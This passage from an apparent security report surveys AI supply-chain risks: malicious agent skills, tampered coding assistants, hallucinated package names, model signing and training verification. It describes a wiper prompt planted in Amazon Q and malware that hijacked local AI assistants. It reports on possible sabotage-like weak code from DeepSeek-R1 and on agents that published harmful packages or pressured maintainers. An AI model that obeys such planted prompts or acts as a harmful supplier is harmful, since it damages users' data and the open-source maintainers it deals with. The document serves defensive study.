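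The calculation depends on the false-positive rate being the same in the registry as in the test, which may not be the case. Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. At the 5% rate from their test, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms. It flagged only 620 skills, and they confirmed 400 of those by hand, a precision of 65%. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the skills scanned. Popular skills tend to install things and connect to accounts, so the harmless half of the test was probably much harder to classify than the average skill in a registry. The registries hadn't yet confirmed the 400 when the paper appeared, and the number of malicious skills MalSkills missed is unknown.

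In a larger scan, Chen and colleagues' tool flagged 2,414 of 138,133 real skills, but the ones with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools. The scan covered only the skills' main instruction files, so it would have missed anything hidden in a script.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the team follows the hypothetical scanner with a sandbox run that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless ones. About 139 of the 154 malicious skills would still be flagged. If the sandbox's errors were unrelated to the scanner's, it would repeat only 2% of the scanner's false alarms. But many of the harmless skills that a scanner flags are security tools or password managers, which also look suspicious in a sandbox.

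| Share of the scanner's false alarms that the sandbox repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated mistakes) | 39 | 78% |
| 15% | 295 | 32% |
| 50% | 982 | 12% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because in Liu and colleagues' study, 605 of the 4,130 unconfirmed skills from the static scan (just under 15%) also looked suspicious in the sandbox. In that row, precision still rises from 7% to 32%, but the sandbox misses 15 malicious skills that the scanner had caught.

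Chen and colleagues found some evidence that a static scan and a language model miss different attacks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 run malicious skills in a sandbox and recorded whether it detected the threat. Claude detected 84% of the skills that run a hidden program, while the static scan detected 42%. For payloads concealed inside other data, Claude detected 56% and the static scan 93%. The two weren't tested on exactly the same set of skills, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

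Scanners on real marketplaces often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Two scanners agreed in flagging 1,629 skills, three agreed on 540, and all five agreed on only 33. *After the Party* (2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Some of this disagreement comes from loose labels, since ClawHub's language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious".

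Acting only when several scanners agree can miss malicious skills. Two scanners may disagree because one checks code and the other checks instructions, and each may be right about attacks that the other can't detect. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that most ClawHub skills with a final verdict of malicious got it because of malware in their code, which one of the three scanners largely doesn't look for. Guo and colleagues tested a rule that three tools had to agree: Sentry's scanner, a scanner for ordinary software packages, and a detector of harmful prompts. The false-positive rate fell from 23% to between 1% and 2%, but recall fell from 98% to about 36%. When they instead flagged a skill if any of the three flagged it, the best combination did no better than Sentry's scanner alone.

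## Coding assistants and the software packages they bring in

The team's agent program is a dependency like any other, except that it can read the code base, edit files and run commands with the developer's permissions. It is also a supplier, because it writes code for the team's product and chooses packages to install. The team therefore has to worry about the program itself, the libraries it depends on, and the code and packages it adds to the product.

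### A tampered release of the assistant

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs as an extension in the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, AWS distributed version 1.84.0 of the extension with code that an attacker had added. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it.

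Tenable's database entry on the incident, *CVE-2025-8217*, says the code ran when the extension started and tried to call the assistant's command-line tool. The code contained a prompt designed to destroy data, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), which relied on reporting by 404 Media. The attacker didn't have to write a program to find and delete files, because the assistant could already do both.

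A syntax error by the attacker kept the call from working, and AWS reports that the code changed nothing on customers' systems. The extension had more than 964,000 installs over its lifetime, but that isn't the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

AWS released the tampered version through its normal channel on 17 July, so comparing it with AWS's own copy would not have revealed the tampering. AWS published its warning on 23 July.

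### Malware that uses an assistant already installed

In August 2025, attackers used coding assistants without tampering with them. They published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects that has about 6 million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the maintainers' account. The attackers exploited a flaw in the automated checks on Nx's GitHub repository to get a token, a password-like credential, that let them write to the repository. They used it to run the project's publishing process with their own script, which stole the token Nx used to publish on npm.

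The malicious versions included a script that ran straight after installation. It searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. Npm removed the packages after about four hours. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, GitHub did not hide the repositories holding the stolen data until 9:05 UTC on 27 August, about eight and a half hours after the attackers published the last malicious version.

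A developer could have vetted the assistant perfectly and still lost data this way. The malware used the assistant's permission to read files and its ability to follow requests in plain English. Approval prompts may not help much, since whoever starts an assistant can often choose its settings, and in this case the malware started it.

Nx normally publishes its packages with provenance records. The malicious versions had none, so the maintainers could tell that their own build process hadn't produced them. This helped the investigation but didn't protect users, because npm installs packages with or without these records.

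### A compromised library beneath AI applications

Many agent programs call language models through LiteLLM, the library whose backdoored release copied users' cloud credentials in March 2026.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. The company hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, and they believe the build fetched a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

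The attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so a reviewer who read the repository would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, identifies this mismatch between source code and published package as the warning sign to watch for.

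LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the payload in version 1.82.7 was in the library's server code. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file. NHS Digital (2026) warned that the malicious code would run every time Python started in an environment where that version was installed, even if no program used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the code because a bug in it started an endless chain of processes and crashed the machine.

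LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is easier to believe, because people and automated builds normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every install fetched a malicious version. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, there would be about 258,000 installs. PyPI estimates on that basis that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version available.

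Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies. Some people were at risk without choosing to install LiteLLM, because they had installed an agent framework or a tool server that listed it as a dependency without a fixed version.

AI companies depend on such libraries too. OpenAI was among the victims of the TanStack attack in May 2026. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack affected two employees' devices and exposed a limited number of internal credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine. An attacker with a working certificate could have passed off a fake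 application as OpenAI's.

### A hijacked version of an official tool server

Postman makes software for testing the interfaces between programs and publishes its own MCP server on npm. (It is unrelated to Postmark, whose name a stranger used for postmark-mcp.) In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 published infected versions of Postman's packages. A worm is malware that spreads by itself, in this case by using stolen credentials to infect every package the victim can publish. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025) lists 51 infected versions of 17 packages, including versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of the MCP server.

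Chehab's later *Root Cause Analysis* explains how the worm got in. On 23 November, it infected packages from another project, AsyncAPI, that some Postman services use. About five hours later, an automated Postman build ran for a repository without a proper lockfile, a file that records the exact version and hash of every package to install. The build therefore accepted the infected AsyncAPI packages. The build also had access to an npm token that could publish Postman's packages, and the worm used it to publish three infected versions of each of the 17 within fifteen minutes.

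Postman's staff noticed the unusual activity about three hours after that build started. They removed 13 of the packages themselves, but npm's rules prevented them from removing the other four because other public packages depended on them. Chehab says the infected packages were available for about six hours, but according to his timeline, the 13 were available for a little over five hours and the other four for nearly 11.

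OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025) records that the worm stole credentials, published them on GitHub and could destroy the user's home folder. The entry appeared about half an hour after npm removed the last infected package, so a team that checked the database before installing the server would have found no warning while the malicious versions were available.

Checking the publisher wouldn't have helped either, since the packages carried Postman's name and came from its account. NowSecure (2025), a mobile security company, reported that infected Postman packages had exposed secrets in its own build system.

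The prefix "@postman/" is called a scope, and only its owner can publish under it. This protection is lost if somebody leaves the prefix out. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) describes a package that used the name of an official database tool server without its scope. On installation, it sent the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. Its author called it a research experiment on this kind of confusion, but OSV lists it as malicious because it collected the information without consent.

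### Package names that models invent

Coding assistants can also suggest plausible names for packages that don't exist. If a developer tries to install one, the registry returns an error and no harm is done. But if an attacker has registered the name for a malicious package, the same command installs the malware. This attack is called slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!*, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the tasks came from questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) were of packages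 that didn't exist, with 205,474 different invented names among them.

An attacker needs package names that models will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. So an attacker can find many recurring names by repeating prompts, and lowering the randomness of a model's output doesn't remove them.

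The table compares this study with two newer ones.

| Study | Models | Share of mentioned packages that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open | 21.7% |
| Churilov | 5 released between October 2025 and March 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | 8, some with under 2 billion parameters (Python only) | 24.7% |

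In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) reused the tasks of Spracklen and colleagues on newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of these contained an invented package name. The one open-weight model, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial ones. But *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that nearly half of the packages named by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters were invented. Model size and quality probably matter more than whether the weights are public. In the same study, letting the models look up relevant packages before answering cut the average rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

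All of these rates depend on how the researchers counted. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, the line "import PIL" correctly imports the image library Pillow. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such lines as mistakes, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The comparison with 2024 is also rough, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models which packages the code needed, while Churilov extracted them from the models' answers.

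All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several assistants. Attackers cannot register some of these names, because they belong to a protected scope or the registry blocks them.

Churilov also found that after about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of these packages contained malware. The list of 104 names had been accidentally public during that time, but people registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones. With so few names, the comparison could reliably detect only a rise to about 10% or more. If the registered names were typical of the rest, roughly one answer in 3,000 or 4,000 would contain one, and most of those packages may be harmless. The risk is small for a single developer but more serious for a company whose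 agents install packages all day without anyone reading the names.

Checking that a package exists before installing it filters out only unregistered names, which are harmless, and passes the ones an attacker has registered. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the wrong names that their detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which is right in an import statement but wrong in an install command. Their detector also uses a classifier trained on features of the name and of the package's PyPI entry. Even with it, only 76% of runs produced code free of wrong names.

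### Weak code, deliberate or accidental

A model can also harm its user through the code it writes. For example, an assistant might build a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which lets an attacker send commands to the database. Human programmers have made this mistake for decades, and the training data contains many examples of it. The code looks the same whether the model learned the mistake from that data or somebody trained it to sabotage certain users. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 40% of the code from early models contained a well-known type of vulnerability, so one flaw is almost no evidence of sabotage.

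The evidence has to come from comparing many answers. If a model writes weak code more often for one kind of user, with everything else the same, something about those users is affecting the code.

The security company CrowdStrike ran such a test on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, and published the results in November 2025. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording, most of which added irrelevant details about the user or the project, and ran each prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers. Without added details, 19% of the answers had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt described the project as an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive region in China, 27.2% did.

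CrowdStrike suggested that the behaviour might be a side effect of training the model to follow official Chinese positions, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained it to sabotage anyone. The model may have learned to respond negatively to certain subjects, and this could have spread to the code it wrote. Other researchers have seen such spillover, known as emergent misalignment, after training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

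Chance may also account for part of the gap. Fifty tasks run five times each give 250 answers per wording, so 27.2% is 68 answers. Even if wording made no difference, the worst of 121 wordings would probably score several points above average. To distinguish a rate of 19% from one of 27%, a tester needs about 400 independent answers per wording (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). A fresh test of only the suspicious wordings, with more answers for each, would settle whether the gap is real, though not whether anyone intended it.

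The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was intended either. An increase of eight percentage points is small compared with the increase of up to fivefold in the *Sleeper Agents* models. A saboteur would presumably want a more dependable effect, but a small increase is much less likely to be noticed.

The team can fix the code without knowing whether the flaw was intentional, because a reviewer or a vulnerability scanner can find the unsafe query either way. Intent matters when the team decides whether to keep using the model, but a consistently high rate of serious flaws is reason enough to switch.

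### AI agents as harmful suppliers

In 2026, AI agents themselves began to appear as sources of supply-chain threats. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a harmful package during a misconfigured evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project. Willison (2026) describes a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx which claims that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, which may be about the same event, reported that RubyGems had stopped accepting new users after somebody published hundreds of malicious packages in two days.

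A team that installs packages can use the same checks whether a person or an agent published them. Maintainers may have a harder time, because an agent can easily keep up a correspondence with many projects.

### Which checks help against which route

| Route | Code review | Lockfile | Delayed updates | Blocking install scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered assistant (Amazon Q) | By the publisher, before release | Doesn't cover editor extensions | A week would probably have been enough | No effect, since the code ran at startup |
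| Malware using an assistant (Nx) | Only of the published package | Keeps the earlier version | One day was enough | Stops the script |
| Compromised library (LiteLLM) | Only of the published package | Keeps the earlier version | One day was enough | No effect on the payload in the library's code |
| Hijacked tool server (Postman) | Only of the published package | Keeps the earlier version | One day was enough | Stops the worm, which ran during installation |
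| Invented package name | Someone questions the new dependency | No effect on the first install | Helps if someone reports the package in time | Code can still run when the program uses the package |
| Weak generated code | The main defence | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Lockfiles created before the attacks would have prevented most of the damage to users of Nx, LiteLLM and Postman. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't a lockfile, because it has no hashes. Until recently, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a new file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a post by its developer Seth Larson that Willison quotes. Larson knew of no attack that had added files this way. Every repository also needs its own lockfile; the worm at Postman got in through a repository without one.

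PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore package versions newer than a set age, such as three days. That would have protected against all three library attacks, each of which lasted less than half a day. The setting applies only to Python packages, so the team would also need an equivalent for npm and would have to turn off automatic updates for its editor extensions. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, though two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt these by default.

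Researchers scan new uploads to PyPI without waiting for a victim, and delaying installation gives them time to finish. They are more likely to get to a famous library quickly than to an obscure package with an invented name, one of 700 to 800 new projects that PyPI receives each day. The benefit of a delay also depends partly on other people installing new versions immediately. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed somebody's machine, and if everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later.

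Blocking install scripts is easy but gives only limited protection. Some legitimate packages need a script to compile parts of themselves, so the team has to keep a list of exceptions. Malicious code can also run when the program first uses the package, rather than during installation, as it did in LiteLLM 1.82.7.

In the LiteLLM case, reviewers needed to check the package on PyPI, because the repository was clean. Review of an assistant's own work is most useful when the assistant proposes a package the team doesn't already use. A person can then look for the package in the project's official documentation and check how old it is and who publishes it before adding it to the lockfile. This takes a few minutes for each new dependency, which is manageable as long as the assistant isn't allowed to install packages on its own.

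## Signatures, build records and bills of materials

Looking up a component's publisher helps only if the publisher's name still belongs to the same people. On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of an account name and a title, as in Qwen/Qwen3-Coder-Next, and account names can change hands.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name and upload a model under the old model's name. Programs that request the old model then get the new owner's files. If the organisation only deletes the account, requests fail until someone takes the name, so users may notice. If it first transfers its models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and old code keeps working. The redirect ends when a stranger registers the old name, but users see no interruption.

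The two researchers, from Unit 42, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On both, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the models, they got access to the machines running them. The check mark that Vertex AI puts beside such models means only that Google has verified that they can be deployed.

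They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models under names a stranger could register, though this count doesn't show whether any of the projects were attacked. Google now scans for abandoned models every day and blocks their deployment, but anyone who downloads a model by name alone is still at risk. Pinning the model to a commit would prevent a stranger from substituting another one, because the stranger's new repository wouldn't contain that commit. For a first download, the team needs evidence that only the real publisher could have produced.

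### How a publisher signs a model

A digital signature can provide that evidence. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works like this:

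1. The publisher's program lists the files in the model's folder, such as the weights, tokenizer and configuration.
2. It computes a hash of each file and writes the paths and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. One signature is enough for all the files, because changing any of them changes its hash.
4. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file and leaves the model itself unchanged.
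5. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks both the signature and the signer's identity.

Checking the signer's identity matters because anyone can sign a file. If an attacker alters a model and signs it under their own identity, the signature is still mathematically valid. IBM therefore gives users of its Granite models a specific email address to check the signature against. The team should confirm such an address somewhere other than the model's page, since an attacker who takes over the page can change the address too.

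Publishers also have to keep their private keys safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by relying on an ordinary login. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains that the signer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived token. Sigstore checks the token, issues a one-time certificate for that identity, and records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the publisher supplies proof that the log contains the signing. A company that monitors the log can also discover signatures it didn't authorise.

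A signature covers only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested the common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program but not the prompt templates and configuration. Its attack changed the unsigned templates and configuration, so verification still succeeded. Signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, would have blocked the attack.

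The same format works for skills. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signatures that cover a skill's whole folder, including its scripts and reference files.

### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies now sign models. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, IBM signs Granite models, and Red Hat signs the container images in which it distributes Granite. Kaggle, Google's data science site, has tried signing models on its own hub. OpenSSF reports that most users don't see this process but can still verify a signature independently.

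Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, but few did when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That figure is three years old and doesn't cover the newer OpenSSF format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys. The researchers had to rely on the website to report whether each signature was valid, which is little help to someone worried that the website has been compromised.

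Nobody appears to have published a count of how many users verify model signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that operators still have to set up signature checks on downloaded models by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that runs the check automatically before a model starts on a company's servers. The standard signing program was still labelled an alpha release in October 2025, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

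Some users probably rely on badges instead of verifying signatures themselves. NVIDIA displays a "Signed Models" badge on its catalogue pages, which shows that a signature exists but doesn't check the copy a user has downloaded.

Speed is another obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their use. The delay should matter much less to a team that verifies a model only once, after downloading it.

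### The quantized copy that people run

A signature on Qwen's original weights doesn't cover someone else's quantized copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only proves who made it. To prove that the copy came from Qwen's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating the build works well for ordinary software. Debian, a Linux distribution, can rebuild over 96% of its packages to the exact byte.

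*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could independently verify quantized models. It covered the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in the GGUF format. None of the 198 that contained a usable file recorded the full build environment (the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings), so none met the paper's standard for verification. This result is partly due to the standard itself, because GGUF has no field for this information. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

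They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Only one matched when they used the information on the model's page. They added two missing details, the precision chosen for each tensor and whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. Seven of the eight then matched exactly on a standard PC processor.

When the computer merges the two operations, it rounds once instead of twice. The result can differ very slightly, which can change the scale the program chooses for a whole block of weights. When Liu and Tsai turned merging off, two different types of computer produced identical files in all four formats they tested. The model's perplexity changed by 0.06%, which was within the noise. Publishers could therefore make most new files verifiable with almost no downside.

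Accepting a near match would be a poor substitute for requiring an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could scatter changes over up to 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the differences between honest builds, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor, since a faithful copy of a backdoored model contains it too.

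### Build records and why training is harder

A build attestation is a signed record of a build, made by the service that ran it. The service fetches the source code at a particular commit, runs the build instructions, hashes the result, and signs a statement linking the commit, instructions and hash to its own identity. The user checks that the download matches the hash and that the source and service are the ones they expected.

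SLSA grades how far users can rely on such records. Level 1 requires a record, Level 2 requires a hosted service to sign it, and Level 3 adds the isolation that would have blocked the TanStack attack and requires a signing key that builds cannot access. ralphbean's GitHub proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, explains how the documents fit together for a model. The signature establishes the model's integrity and origin, the SLSA record describes how it was built, and the bill of materials lists what went into it.

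A training service could sign a similar record containing hashes of the training code, the dataset, the starting weights and the finished model. The OpenSSF format doesn't yet have standard fields for this, although Maruseac and colleagues plan to add some for training data sources and hardware. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the record, which is a larger problem.

Anyone trying to check a model by repeating its training would need the exact data, which may be private, licensed or too large to share. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its data during training, so no complete dataset exists at the start. They would also need the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples. Even then, rounding would keep the new weights from matching exactly, and repeating a large training run could take months.

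Liu and Tsai found a similar problem in a much simpler calculation. Some quantized models rely on a calibration file, which records how a model responds to sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and text with the same software version. None of its 186 sets of values matched the published file exactly, although the typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

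### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have tried to verify training without requiring an exact match. In Proof of Learning, a method proposed by Jia and colleagues, the developer saves checkpoints during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) lists what the developer hands over: the checkpoints, the data used between them, and other information needed to resume training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result W′ with the developer's weights W. The step passes if

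distance(W′, W) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that allows for differences in rounding.

Checking every step means repeating the entire training run, while checking a random sample takes less computing power but can miss a short deviation. If a developer used undeclared data in one of the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints, checking 50 of them at random would use about 5% of the original computing power and have a 5% chance of including that step. If the developer used undeclared data in 50 of the steps, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 93%.

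Saving the checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters take 14 terabytes, not counting the data needed to resume training. Many companies would also be reluctant to show an outsider their weights and training history.

A dishonest developer may be able to fake a model's training record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes forged histories that use different training examples but produce the same model. If such a forgery goes undetected, the developer can hide the use of some training data. A developer could also start from weights already trained on undeclared data and present them as a fresh model.

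*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed two defences. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards. Because models briefly memorise recent examples, the verifier also checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data the developer claims to have just used. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack on Proof of Learning known at the time. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method doesn't apply when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, which is an important stage in the training of many coding agents.

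A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a claim about training without revealing the data or the weights. In ZkAudit, for example, the developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can then ask for a calculation on the hidden data and verify the answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes, with researchers still measuring which parts of training take the most computation to prove.

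AICert, a system cited in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), uses secure hardware to produce a proof linking the training settings, dataset hashes and finished model. Nobody has to repeat the training, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

A successful proof of any of these kinds would show which data a developer used, but that data could still be poisoned. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning, acknowledges that verifying the training means little without credible information about where the data came from.

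### What a bill of materials records

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for bills of materials, both now cover AI. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a checking tool, shows how CycloneDX lists a model as a component with its own type, records training details in the model's card, and lists each dataset as a separate component of type "data". SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for training settings, known limitations and energy use.

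The entries in a bill of materials are the publisher's claims. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that neither format cryptographically verifies the model's history. A publisher can sign the list, but signing it doesn't make it complete or true.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. Italy and Germany led the work, according to G7 (2026), which groups the elements into clusters, starting with metadata. The document is based on an earlier list from the German agency that included each model's name and creation, the training techniques, and the identity and origin of the datasets.

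The G7 elements are voluntary and supplement the general elements for software, which CISA updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 elements could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document describes a bill of materials as "not sufficient" without tools such as vulnerability scanners.

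Erfan and colleagues measured how much of this information is available on Hugging Face. They automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and scored each bill for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100, and the best models scored 68.7.

| Information | Share of bills of materials that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
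| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

The average score is raised by the full 20 points that every model got for required fields such as the format's name and version. But it may be too low in another respect, because the generator probably failed to extract the models' intended uses. No bill of materials contained this information, although many Hugging Face pages include it. The study measures what a program can collect from public pages, not how complete a list would be if the publisher wrote it.

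A dataset's name is also weak evidence of its contents. Unless the bill of materials gives a version or a hash, the team can't tell which copy the publisher used.

### Four attacks and what each check reveals

The table shows whether each check would reveal the problem to a team that is about to install a model.

| What happened | Hash | Signature | Build or training record | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
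| Someone altered a file on a mirror | Yes, if the expected hash comes from the publisher | Yes, if it covers the file and the team checks the signer's identity | Yes, if the signed record includes the file's hash | Yes, if it includes the file's hash and comes from the publisher |
| A thief uploaded a model through the publisher's account | Only if the team had pinned an earlier hash | Yes, if the thief can't sign as the publisher and the team rejects unsigned files | Yes, if the thief bypassed the usual build and the team requires a record | Only if the thief left the old hashes in it |
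| The publisher turned malicious | No, though a pinned hash shows that the file changed | No | Only if it leads a reviewer to harmful code or data | Only if the publisher lists the harmful part |
| Someone poisoned the data before the publisher signed | No | No | Only if it identifies data already known to be poisoned | Only if it identifies data already known to be poisoned |

If an account is stolen, the protection from signatures depends largely on how the publisher separates uploading from signing. A thief with a GitHub login that controls both can produce a valid Sigstore signature. Large organisations have more accounts to protect. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* reports that in 2023 any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could change all of its models. Build records have the same weakness. The malicious TanStack packages had valid ones, although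 the malicious Nx packages had none.

Signatures wouldn't have helped against postmark-mcp, since its developer could have signed the malicious version just as he signed the harmless ones. A signature might have made him easier to trace afterwards, unless he had used a throwaway account.

Records help with poisoned data mainly after someone discovers the poisoning. A company can then search its records for the dataset's hash and find every model recorded as trained on that dataset. The search can't rule out models whose records omit their training data, and about 61% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' study had no dataset information.

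## Screening, isolation and monitoring in practice

### A marketplace that added screening

At the time of the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub let almost anyone publish a skill. In February 2026 it began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs a new skill's files into one archive and looks up its hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal hasn't analysed that archive, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model checks the instructions and scripts for signs of danger. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day, which helps when VirusTotal adds detection for new malware but not when a skill fetches different instructions from a website. ClawHub also added its own review system,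 ClawScan, which combines the scanners' findings with information about the skill and its publisher.

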